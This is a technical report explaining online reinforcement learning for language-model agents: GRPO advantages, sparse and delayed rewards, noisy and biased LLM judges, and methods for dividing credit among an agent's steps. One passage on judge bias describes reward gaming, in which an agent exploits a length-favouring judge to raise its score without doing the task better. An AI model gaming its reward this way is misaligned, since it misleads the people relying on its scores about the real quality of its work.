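# Online reinforcement learning for language-model agents: sparse and delayed rewards, and noisy LLM judges

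## How a language-model agent is trained by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it did and making the better-scored behavior more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to write from large amounts of text. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides this use into three periods. From 2022, developers trained chat models on single answers, each scored by a second model that had learned from human preferences. From 2023, they trained models to reason at length about mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer. Since 2024, they have also trained agents, language models that work on a task over several steps, using tools or acting in an environment such as a website or a code repository.

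An agent often gets its reward only at the end of a long task, and for many of these tasks no program can tell good work from bad. Developers then use another language model as a judge, which may give the same work different scores on different occasions. How much an agent can learn from such rewards depends on how the training uses the scores to update the model.

The running example in this report is a research agent that receives a question, takes 10 steps of searching and reading, and finishes with an answer. A step is one turn, in which the agent writes some reasoning and an action, usually a search query, and the environment responds with text. An attempt is one complete run from question to answer (papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode). The agent makes 8 attempts at each question, and these form a group. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at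 random. In one, the agent finds the right document early. In another it relies on an outdated page, and in a third it spends its steps on near-identical queries.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built an agent of this kind in *Search-R1*. The model writes out its reasoning, then puts a search query between two markers. When it writes the closing marker, the software pauses it, runs the query, adds the results to the text and lets it continue. This repeats until the model writes an answer or reaches its limit on actions. Ten steps is few by current standards. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent for legal, tax and news work that makes about 17 research calls per attempt, besides the calls that plan the work, condense documents and write the report.

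### One training cycle

A cycle begins with sampling, in which the training software draws a batch of questions and the current policy makes 8 attempts at each. The policy is the rule, set by the model's weights, that the agent uses to choose its next output. As the policy writes, the software records the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) it chose, because the update needs those numbers. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found that writing the attempts token by token took most of the time in a cycle in runs on one or a few processors.

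In the simplest arrangement, each attempt then receives an outcome reward, a single number given at the end for the whole attempt. Jin and colleagues give 1 if the agent's final answer exactly matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise.

The software uses the rewards to compute advantages, which measure how much better or worse an attempt, or a single action, did than expected. The sign of an advantage determines whether the update makes the behavior more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

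Finally, the software changes the weights, and the new policy makes the next batch of attempts. The training is online because the agent learns from attempts that the current or a very recent policy has just produced. Verma warns that attempts from a much older policy corrupt the update without any sign in the training loss. A short lag is tolerable. Chen and colleagues accept attempts from a policy up to five versions old, which lets sampling, judging and updating run at the same time.

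### From a reward to a change in the weights

The aim is to raise the average reward, but nobody can differentiate a search engine's response with respect to the model's weights. The policy gradient gets around this:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and J for the average reward. At position t in an attempt, s_t is everything in front of the agent (the question, its own writing so far, and the text it has retrieved), a_t is the token it chose, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability it gave that token. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. A_t is the advantage, and 𝔼 is the average over attempts by the current policy. The update moves the weights to make each token the agent wrote more likely in proportion to its advantage,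 or less likely if the advantage is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares this to supervised learning in which the agent's own actions serve as the labels, each weighted by how well it turned out.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the derivation. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of the agent's tokens and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so their derivatives are zero and only the terms for the agent's tokens remain. For the research agent, the text of a retrieved page is part of the environment's response. Jin and colleagues therefore exclude retrieved text from the update, and they credit this with keeping training stable.

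The formula also holds with the raw reward in place of the advantage, but the updates then vary more from one batch to the next. Suppose successful attempts earned 11 and failures 10. Every attempt would strongly push up the probabilities of its own tokens, and the difference between success and failure would be only about a tenth of that push. Subtracting the expected reward, called a baseline, removes the part that all attempts share. This reduces the variation between batches without changing the average direction of the updates. The probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, so a constant push on every token cancels out on average.

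Most systems also limit the size of each change. The software compares a token's new probability with the one recorded during sampling. Once the ratio has moved past a set band, typically about 20% either way, moving it further in the favored direction no longer improves the objective. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and a recorded probability of 0.10, raising its probability past 0.12 brings no further improvement until the agent makes new attempts. Some developers also penalize drift from the starting model, though Chen and colleagues do not.

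### Eight attempts, two successes

What counts as the expected reward? Shao and colleagues answered this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which they introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes the expectation from the other attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_8)}$$

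Suppose 2 of the research agent's 8 attempts succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 ≈ 0.433.

| Result | Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Failure | 6 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The eight advantages sum to zero, and each success's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as each failure's. A success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer. A lone success among eight attempts would get +2.65, while with four successes, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. The comparison also adjusts for difficulty, since all eight are attempts at the same question.

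Implementations scale the advantages differently. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by 7 instead of 8 gives +1.62 and −0.54. When all eight rewards are equal, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the question contributes nothing to the reward-driven update. Zhang writes GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which would leave +0.75 and −0.25. Chen and colleagues keep the division because they train on many kinds of task at once, and without it the tasks with the most widely spread rewards would dominate the update.

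GRPO then gives each attempt's advantage to every token the agent wrote in it. If the research agent writes 200 tokens per step, all 2,000 tokens of a successful attempt get +1.73, including those of a pointless search at step 3. If the agent finds the right document at step 4 but misreads it at step 9 and fails, the tokens of both steps get −0.58.

Rewarding only the outcome can still work, because good searches should turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. The misplaced credit therefore tends to cancel, though this takes many attempts. Jin and colleagues trained a useful search agent with outcome rewards alone. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, its relative improvement over methods that supply a model with retrieved text was 41% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The questions had short answers that a program could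 match, which is a favorable case for outcome rewards.

A step reward, which papers often call a process reward, scores a single step and so gives the update more local feedback. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a trained model scores each step of a solution. The software normalizes these scores across the whole group and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. If the research agent were trained this way, a token in step 4 would get the sum for steps 4 to 10, and the scores for steps 1 to 3 would no longer directly affect what it gets.

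Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO took its limit on the size of changes, obtains local advantages without step rewards. It trains a critic, a second model that predicts at each point how much reward is still to come. Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 at the start of an attempt and 0.60 once the agent has found the right document, but the attempt then fails. In the simplest form of the calculation, finding the document receives an advantage of +0.35, and the later mistakes share −0.60. The total is −0.25, the same as the group comparison gave a failed attempt before division, but different steps now receive different amounts. The benefit depends on the critic's accuracy. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the critic is usually about as large as the agent's own model, which adds a lot of memory and computation, and that accurate predictions at every token are hard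 to learn when only the last token receives a reward.

### Rare, late and judged rewards

Rewards are sparse when the agent rarely receives one, or rarely receives a positive one. A research agent that answers 1 question in 100 correctly will usually fail all eight attempts in a group. All eight then receive the same outcome reward, so comparing their rewards provides no signal for the update.

Delayed rewards are a separate problem from sparse ones. An agent that succeeds half the time gets plenty of rewards, but each still arrives after step 10 and doesn't show which steps earned it. Working that out is called credit assignment. Zhang's survey shows how much the problem has grown. A grade-school mathematics problem takes a model 200 to 800 tokens in a single turn, while repairing real software in the SWE-bench benchmark takes 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more.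 Checking individual steps is seldom easy either, because whether a search query was good, for example, depends on what it returns.

The remaining difficulty is where the reward comes from. A program can match a date or run a test, but it cannot decide whether the reasoning in a ten-page legal report is good. Chen and colleagues use programs wherever they can check the result, for instance to catch invented citations, and language-model judges for qualities such as reasoning and drafting. Developers can also have a judge score single steps. Whether a judge scores the whole result or single steps, its errors enter the reward, and these errors come in two kinds.

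Judge noise is variation in a judge's scores for work of the same quality, while judge bias is a consistent error in one direction. Suppose experts would give report A 0.60 and report B, which is longer, 0.50. A noisy judge scores each report five times, giving A 0.50, 0.70, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.60, and B 0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50. The averages match the experts' scores, but using only the first score for each report would put B above A. A biased judge that overrates length might give A 0.60 and B 0.70 every time. Its scores have no noise, so averaging more of them would not correct the ranking.

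Chen and colleagues measure the judge's noise by scoring the same output repeatedly, and separately test whether its scores agree with those of experts. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise, but the judge's expected score may still be wrong. In training they call the judge only once per output, so the update includes the full noise of a single score.

Bias and noise in the judge's scores affect GRPO differently. If a judge adds 0.20 to every report's score, the group mean also rises by 0.20, so subtracting the mean removes the error. If it adds 0.20 only to long reports, repeated updates push the policy toward longer reports. This can lead to reward gaming, in which the agent raises its reward without doing the task better. Noise raises or lowers each attempt's advantage at random, so the agent needs more attempts to reveal real differences in quality.

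## Checking whether final outcomes alone give enough signal

Before training an agent, a developer can run a pilot to estimate how much it will learn from outcome rewards. In the pilot, the agent attempts each task in a sample several times. Rare rewards and delayed rewards require separate calculations from the results.

### How often a group contains both success and failure

GRPO produces nonzero advantages for a question only if the group contains at least one success and one failure. Suppose each of G attempts succeeds independently with probability p. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance of a mixed group:

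$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% | 96% |

With a success rate of 1% and groups of 8, about 92 questions in 100 contribute nothing to the update. The signal fades again once the agent has mastered its tasks, because a success rate of 95% produces as few mixed groups, those with both successes and failures, as a rate of 5%. *DRIFT* (2026) defines medium difficulty as at least 80% of groups being mixed, which for groups of 8 means success rates from 20% to 80%.

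The formula also gives a group size. When p is small, p^G is negligible, and Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, solve for the number of attempts that makes a target share τ of groups mixed:

$$G \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts needs 32 attempts for an 80% chance of at least one success. At a 1% success rate, it needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance. Pu and colleagues treat these numbers as minimums because the pilot gives only a rough estimate of the success rate and real attempts are not fully independent.

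The formula applies to one task at a time. If the agent always solves half the tasks in a pool and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 50%, yet no group is mixed. Counting the mixed groups in the pilot is therefore safer than putting the average success rate into the formula. With 200 questions and 8 attempts at each, the count estimates the share of mixed groups to within about 7 percentage points.

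Estimates for single tasks are much rougher. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses four attempts per task and adds half a success and half a failure to the count. Four failures then give an estimated success rate of 10% instead of zero. At that rate, all 8 attempts in a group fail 43% of the time, so the task may still be worth keeping.

Verma recommends logging the share of uniform groups during training as well, with all-failed and all-successful groups counted separately to show whether the tasks are too hard or too easy. The average reward can mislead. One of Verma's runs had a reward of 0.000 for 156 training cycles because the task was too hard for the model. In another run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, 70% of cycles showed zero reward and Verma nearly stopped the run, but the model was learning steadily from the mixed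 groups in the other cycles.

Grading errors cause some mixed groups. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct attempts at random, 34% of groups with eight correct attempts will look mixed. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates this from the same formula, with the error rate in place of p. When the grader fails one attempt in such a group, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven get +0.35, though all eight were equally good. Reading a sample of the mixed groups, especially those with a single failure, would reveal these errors.

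### How little the outcome reveals about one step

Success can become rare when the reward comes only after many steps. Suppose an agent must get every step right and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. It then completes a 10-step task in 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰), a 20-step task in 36% and a 50-step task in 8%. At 100 steps it succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, and only about 5% of groups of 8 attempts contain both successes and failures. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so this model is pessimistic for tasks that allow a second try.

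Even an agent that succeeds half the time learns slowly which steps helped. Suppose that at step 3 the research agent can search either a general index or a specialist one, and that choosing the specialist index raises its chance of success from 50% to 55%. How many attempts would it take to detect the difference from outcomes alone? At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives, for each option,

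$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

Here 0.25 is the variance of a success-or-failure outcome when the success rate is near 50%, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The two options together need about 3,140 attempts, or 390 groups of 8. Halving the difference would quadruple the number of attempts needed. Detecting the effect of an action that adds 30 percentage points would take about 44 attempts per option.

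Training adds up small updates across thousands of questions, so the signal at each step doesn't have to be statistically significant. The calculation still shows why agents trained on outcome rewards learn decisive actions much faster than slightly useful ones.

### Why longer attempts give noisier updates

With one final reward, an attempt's contribution to the policy gradient is its advantage multiplied by a sum with one term per token. The terms are partly random because the agent samples its tokens, and the variance of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, identify this variance as a main cause of a common failure in long-horizon training, in which a model improves for hundreds of cycles before the gradient suddenly surges and performance collapses.

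The variance can grow faster than the sequence length. Multiplying all the terms by the same reward can make them vary together, and a sequence of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of terms that might do so. In the worst case, the variance therefore grows with the square of the length, as the AI researcher Eric Jang explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026), a correction to remarks on a podcast.

With a single final reward, treating each token as a separate action gives the same calculation as treating the whole answer as one action, because the reward still to come is the same at every token. With a reward at each step, separate treatment has lower variance, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards and the calculation can leave them out. This contradicts Jang's earlier statement that separate treatment has higher variance. For example, if 10 steps have independent rewards, each with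 a variance of 1, crediting every step with the total reward gives each step a reward variance of 10. Counting only current and later rewards gives the first step a variance of 10 and the last a variance of 1, with an average of 5.5 across all steps.

This compares two ways of using the same step rewards, so it does not show that adding step rewards to an outcome reward always reduces variance. Jang also cautions that rewards for individual tokens are often badly specified.

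A better baseline can reduce the variance without any step rewards. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, gives all attempts equal weight, although some contribute far more noise than others. Li and colleagues use a weighted mean that changes from token to token:

$$B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)} R^{(i)}}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{j \le t}\Big(1 - 2\pi_j(a_j) + \sum_v \pi_j(v)^2\Big)$$

R is an attempt's final reward, i numbers the attempts, π_j(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at position j, and a_j is the token the agent chose there. The expression in brackets approximates the squared size of that token's gradient term. When the agent chooses between two tokens, the expression equals 0.0002 if the chosen token had a probability of 99%, and 0.5 if it had a probability of 50%. Uncertain choices therefore add more to an attempt's weight.

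Suppose a successful attempt has accumulated a weight of 10 and a failed one a weight of 30. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The weighted mean is 10/40 = 0.25, which gives +0.75 and −0.25, so the failed attempt, which is noisier, gets the smaller advantage in absolute value. The sum of each weight times its squared advantage, a rough measure of noise, falls from 10 to 7.5.

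In tests on mathematics problems, Li and colleagues got about the same performance with 4 attempts per question as with 32, while using 66% to 68% fewer tokens. With their method, a 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code peaked at 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 27.6% with GRPO. The method needs no extra model or gradient calculation. Li and colleagues tried it with at most 10 rounds of tool use and left search agents to future work. It also cannot help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, because any weighted mean of equal rewards equals the ordinary mean.

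### Getting more signal from the same reward

If the pilot produces too few mixed groups, the developer can keep the same outcome reward and change the starting model, the tasks or the number of attempts.

A supervised warm start trains the model to imitate successful attempts, made by people or a stronger model, before reinforcement learning begins. If this raised the success rate from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of 8 attempts that contain both successes and failures would rise from 8% to 57%. Most of the effort goes into collecting the demonstrations, since the training itself is quick. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) reports that on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, a GRPO update took 13.6 times as long as a supervised one because it needs fresh attempts.

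Evidence conflicts on how necessary a warm start is. Pu and colleagues trained a strong agent without one on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps. They report that earlier researchers found that skipping the warm start made AppWorld scores collapse.

Choosing tasks of medium difficulty requires some pilot attempts, and the choice goes out of date as the agent improves. Ellison and colleagues therefore try to predict which tasks will become useful. They train briefly on 512 tasks and measure the success rate on every task before and after. They then favor tasks that have moved from near-certain failure into the mixed range, but sample uniformly a quarter of the time so that no task is dropped. This preparation used 14.7% as many attempts as the main run. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of mixed groups rose from 45.8% to 60.7%, but average accuracy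 on mathematics tests rose only from 37.7% to 39.5%.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* that concentrating on the most informative data may weaken learning on rare cases. Pu and colleagues keep even the hardest tasks in the pool, because only these still provide signal once the agent has mastered the easier ones.

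*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards every uniform group during training and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Each update therefore draws on the same number of useful questions. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. Total training time barely changed because the model needed fewer updates.

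Resampling may slow training more for agents. With groups of 8, the software must draw an average of 1/P_mixed groups for each one it keeps, which is about 3 at a success rate of 5% and 13 at 1%. In training runs on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, sampling already took about 95% of the time, according to *Selective Rollout* (2026), so each discarded group there lengthens the run by almost the full time spent on it. Resampling also doesn't make successes more common. At a success rate of 1%, each one still takes 100 attempts on average.

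Another remedy moves attempts from easy tasks to hard ones. *STEP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that when every task gets the same number of attempts, about 60% of successful attempts early in training come from tasks with success rates above 80%. Its method, also called STEP, keeps a running success rate for each task. It reserves one of a task's 16 attempts and may give each of the others to a task with a success rate between 0 and 60%. The chance of giving an attempt away is about 95% for a task the agent solves 90% of the time, and 2% for one it solves 20% of the time. STEP helps with tasks the agent rarely solves, but tasks it has never solved get no extra attempts.

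STEP scored 23.8% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, against 18.9% for ordinary GRPO. On AndroidWorld, which uses phone apps, STEP scored 45.7% and GRPO scored 31.0%. Moving attempts accounts for only part of these gaps, because STEP also computes advantages differently, and its agent could take 30 turns on OSWorld while the GRPO agent could take 20. Removing only the sampling rule lowered STEP's score from 23.8% to 21.7% on OSWorld and from 62.5% to 57.0% on the training tasks.

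Developers can also start with short tasks and lengthen them. In the 95%-per-step example, an agent that starts 20 steps from the end of a 50-step task succeeds 36% of the time instead of 8%. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) creates such head starts from the agent's own attempts at software repair. When only one or two attempts in a group of 8 succeed, the method replays the opening of a successful one and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds more than about half the time, the method shortens the head start. When six or seven attempts succeed, the method instead replays the opening of a failed one, which makes the task harder.

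Ordinary training with groups of 8 kept only about 26 of the 64 groups in each batch with a 14-billion-parameter model, and 31 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Replay raised these numbers to about 37 and 40, and the two models reached the ordinary runs' best scores 2.01 and 1.55 times as fast. The drawback is mostly extra engineering work, because the software must store attempts, rerun their actions to restore the environment, and exclude the replayed tokens from the update. In a separate test on mathematics, head starts alone gave a speedup of only 1.13 times, compared with 1.92 when Zhu and colleagues also made easy problems harder. The method also needs at least one success to replay, so the developer has to supply easier versions of tasks the agent never solves.

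### Where outcome rewards were enough

The strongest recent case for relying on final outcomes alone is Pu and colleagues' AppWorld agent. Each attempt took dozens of turns and earned a reward of 1 only if it passed every test at the end. Earlier researchers had used groups of at most 8 attempts per task, and some had dropped the hardest tasks as harmful. Pu and colleagues suspected that the problem with those tasks was that too few groups contained both successes and failures, so they used larger groups and kept all the tasks. They also made only one update per batch and penalized drift from the starting model, to keep the policy from narrowing as it trained repeatedly on the same tasks.

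Their 14-billion-parameter model completed 86.9% of the tasks in AppWorld's normal test set and 67.6% in its harder one, topping the public leaderboard in February 2026. It scored more than 50 percentage points higher than the untrained model, though some of the result may come from its larger interaction budget at test time. The same approach raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 16.6 points.

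Pu and colleagues conclude that step rewards often make up for too few attempts. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, favor rewards for completed subtasks, because the group size needed to avoid uniform groups grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the success rate. The success rate in the pilot largely determines which view applies. Getting both successes and failures in 80% of groups takes 32 attempts per task at a success rate of 5%, which many developers can run, but about 1,600 at 0.1%.

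## Dividing credit for the outcome among the agent's steps

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so a good search loses credit whenever the agent makes a mistake later. Several newer methods compute a separate advantage for each step from the same attempts and final reward, without prompting a judge.

A shortened version of the research agent shows how they differ. In each of 8 attempts at one question, the agent starts from the same page of search results, opens a document and answers. In four attempts it opens the right document, then answers correctly in three and misreads the document in one. In the other four it opens an outdated page and fails. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. Without division by the standard deviation, GRPO gives both steps of a successful attempt +0.625 and both steps of a failed one −0.375, so opening the right document gets +0.625 three times and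 −0.375 once.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, compare single steps as well as whole attempts. Their method, GiGPO, searches the group for states that occur more than once, where a state is in practice the text that the environment showed the agent. It then compares how well things went after each action the agent took from that state:

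$$A(a_t) = A^E + \omega A^S(a_t), \qquad A^S(a_t) = R_t - \mathrm{mean}(R \text{ from the same state}), \qquad R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

A^E is the attempt's GRPO advantage, and A^S is the step advantage, which has a weight of ω = 1. R_t is the discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards from step t onward, each multiplied by γ = 0.95 once for every step of delay. A variant that divides both advantages by their standard deviations did worse on some of the harder tasks.

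In the example, ignoring the discount, the four attempts that reach the right document have returns of 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Misreading the document gets a step advantage of −0.75. Adding the attempt's advantage of −0.375 gives −1.125, the largest penalty in the group, so GiGPO has located the mistake. But it also penalizes opening the right document in the same attempt. That step gets −0.375 from each comparison, or −0.75 in total, because its return was also 0.

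The discount matters when an agent returns to a state. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Suppose the agent clicks the wrong item on a results page, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. The wrong click has a return of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, and the right click has a return of 0.95. In another attempt, the agent clicks "next page" on the same results page and fails, so that click has a return of 0. The step advantages are +0.25 for the wrong item, +0.35 for the right one and −0.60 for "next page". These rank the clicks correctly, but the wrong click still earns positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

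GiGPO needs no second model and no extra attempts. Its bookkeeping took 0.54 seconds of a training cycle of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. Its main assumption is that states recur. This holds in ALFWorld, where *PGPO* (2026) found that only 3.2% of actions came from a state with no match. It holds less well for search agents. *KnowGPO* (2026) matched their steps by the similarity of the retrieved text, and only 51.8% of steps had another step to compare with. A step without a match is alone in its group, so its return equals the group mean. Its step advantage is therefore zero, and it keeps only its GRPO advantage.

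Looser matching works when the differences between observations are irrelevant. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by adding irrelevant sentences to every ALFWorld observation and merging observations with more than 95% similar text. The agent succeeded 95.3% of the time, compared with 95.0% with clean text and exact matching. In search, the agent's progress can differ greatly between steps with similar text. *KnowGPO* gives the example of two steps with a similarity of 0.987, where the agent had established none of the 12 required conditions at one and 8 at the other. *KnowGPO* therefore matches steps by what the agent has learned so far.

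### Passing value backwards

A critic can assign credit without any matching. Ordinary PPO asks it for a prediction at every token, while Turn-PPO treats a whole step as one action and needs one prediction per step. The usual formula, generalized advantage estimation, adds up the changes in the prediction from step t onward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

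V(s) is the critic's prediction of the reward still to come, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly later changes in that prediction affect the credit for earlier steps. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.25 to 0.60 when the agent finds the right document, drops to 0.10 when it misreads the document, and the attempt then fails. The changes are +0.35, −0.50 and −0.10. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, the step that found the document gets +0.35. With λ = 1 it gets −0.25, the same as if the credit had not been divided among the steps. With λ = 0.8 it gets 0.35 − 0.40 − 0.064 ≈ −0.11. Lowering λ makes the credit depend more on the critic's accuracy and less on the randomness of later steps.

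Zhang reports that Turn-PPO was more stable than its PPO baselines and ended with better scores on WebShop and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. PPO requires a second large model, and how well that model learns varies a lot. Feng and colleagues' ordinary PPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 54.4% on ALFWorld, far below the 72.8% they got with GRPO. With the same starting model, *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% for PPO and 81.8% for GRPO.

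Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *GAGPO*, keep the formula but replace the critic with an average over the group:

$$\bar V(s) = \mathrm{mean}(R \text{ over all visits to } s)$$

In the example, the results page has a value of 0.375, the right document 0.75 and the outdated page 0. Opening the right document raises the value by 0.375, and misreading it then lowers the value by 0.75. With λ = 0.8 and no discount, opening the right document gets an advantage of 0.375 − 0.60 = −0.225 in the attempt that fails and 0.375 + 0.20 = +0.575 in the three that succeed. Answering from the outdated page gets an advantage of 0 because every attempt failed from there, and opening that page gets the negative advantage instead. GAGPO then standardizes the advantages across all steps in the group.

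Unlike GiGPO, GAGPO does not add the attempt's own advantage to every step. When Zhu and colleagues added it, success on ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 93.5% to 88.2%. Setting λ to 0 gave 85.8%, and removing the discount gave 82.7%. Some of GAGPO's gain comes from limiting the size of an update for each action as a whole instead of for each token, which is separate from dividing credit. Without that change, GAGPO scored 89.6%.

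GAGPO depends more heavily on recurring states than GiGPO does. If a state occurs only once, its value is that attempt's own return. If the states before and after a step each occur only once, the change in value is r_t + γR_{t+1} − R_t, which is always zero. All attempts share the starting state, so in a group where no other state recurs, the first step gets all the credit and every later step gets none. GiGPO would fall back to GRPO in the same group. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rare matches weaken their method and suggest grouping similar states.

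### Merging attempts into a graph

SALT, Li and colleagues' method, starts from the GRPO advantages and adjusts only the steps that attempts have in common. It lays the attempts out as a graph in which nodes are states and edges are actions. Two steps merge if they start in the same state, take the same action and lead to the same next state. Each merged step then gets the average advantage of the n steps in its set:

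$$A' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_j$$

Steps that do not merge keep their original advantages. The reasoning is that steps shared by good and bad attempts are mostly neutral and the distinctive ones decide the outcome. In the example, opening the right document gets an advantage of (3 × 0.625 − 0.375)/4 = +0.375 in all four attempts, including the one that later fails. Misreading the document occurs only once, so it keeps its original −0.375.

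Averaging does not change the total advantage an action receives. The four advantages for opening the right document add up to 1.5 under both GRPO and SALT. If the agent saw the same text and wrote the same tokens in every attempt, the two methods would give nearly the same update. In practice, an agent reaches the same action through different reasoning, and averaging keeps the update from favoring one version of the reasoning just because that attempt happened to turn out better.

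Li and colleagues define a state as the last three pairs of actions and observations. Using only one pair merged steps from different situations and lowered performance, while using five left few steps to merge. The groups also have to be large enough, because ordinary GRPO did slightly better with 4 attempts per task. The calculation took 0.15 seconds in a cycle of about 286 seconds.

SALT also ran on AppWorld, where it had to match the agent's free-form code by similarity of meaning. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SALT raised GRPO's task completion from 61.5% to 66.2% on the normal test set, but only from 36.3% to 36.8% on the harder one. These averages come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so they don't show how much the gain would vary if training were repeated.

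In SALT, a step that occurs only once keeps the advantage of the whole attempt, even if the step contributed little to the outcome. *Back to the Definition* (2026) criticizes this and instead estimates such a step's advantage from the values of neighboring states in the graph, with better results.

### Learning step rewards from better and worse attempts

In open conversation, the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, get step rewards there by training a second language model alongside the agent. Their method, iStar, pairs a better attempt at a task with a worse one, as ranked by the outcome reward. It defines the reward for a step as

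$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where π_φ is the second model, π_old is the agent's previous policy, x is the task, o_{1:t} is what the agent has observed, and β is a scaling constant. Training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{+} - \sum_t r_t^{-}\Big)$$

The plus and minus signs mark the better and worse attempts, and σ converts the difference into a probability that the better one wins. This applies direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on preferences, to whole attempts. If the old policy gave a search query a probability of 0.20 and the second model gives it 0.30, the logarithm of their ratio is +0.41. If the second model gives it 0.10 instead, the logarithm is −0.69. The software standardizes these rewards over all steps in the group, multiplies them by a weight, and adds them to the attempts'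 advantages.

The weakness is that the training objective depends only on each attempt's total. If the better attempt should lead by one point, giving that point to a good search or to a stock phrase in the final answer fits the pair equally well. The second model can learn to distinguish them only from many pairs in which good searches and stock phrases occur separately. Liu and colleagues prove that their objective corresponds to a preference model with a reward for each step, but this does not prove that each reward measures what the step contributed.

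iStar also needs memory and computation for the second model, much as PPO does for its critic. In single training runs on WebShop, rewarding whole steps gave 89.1% success and rewarding tokens gave 82.0%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%.

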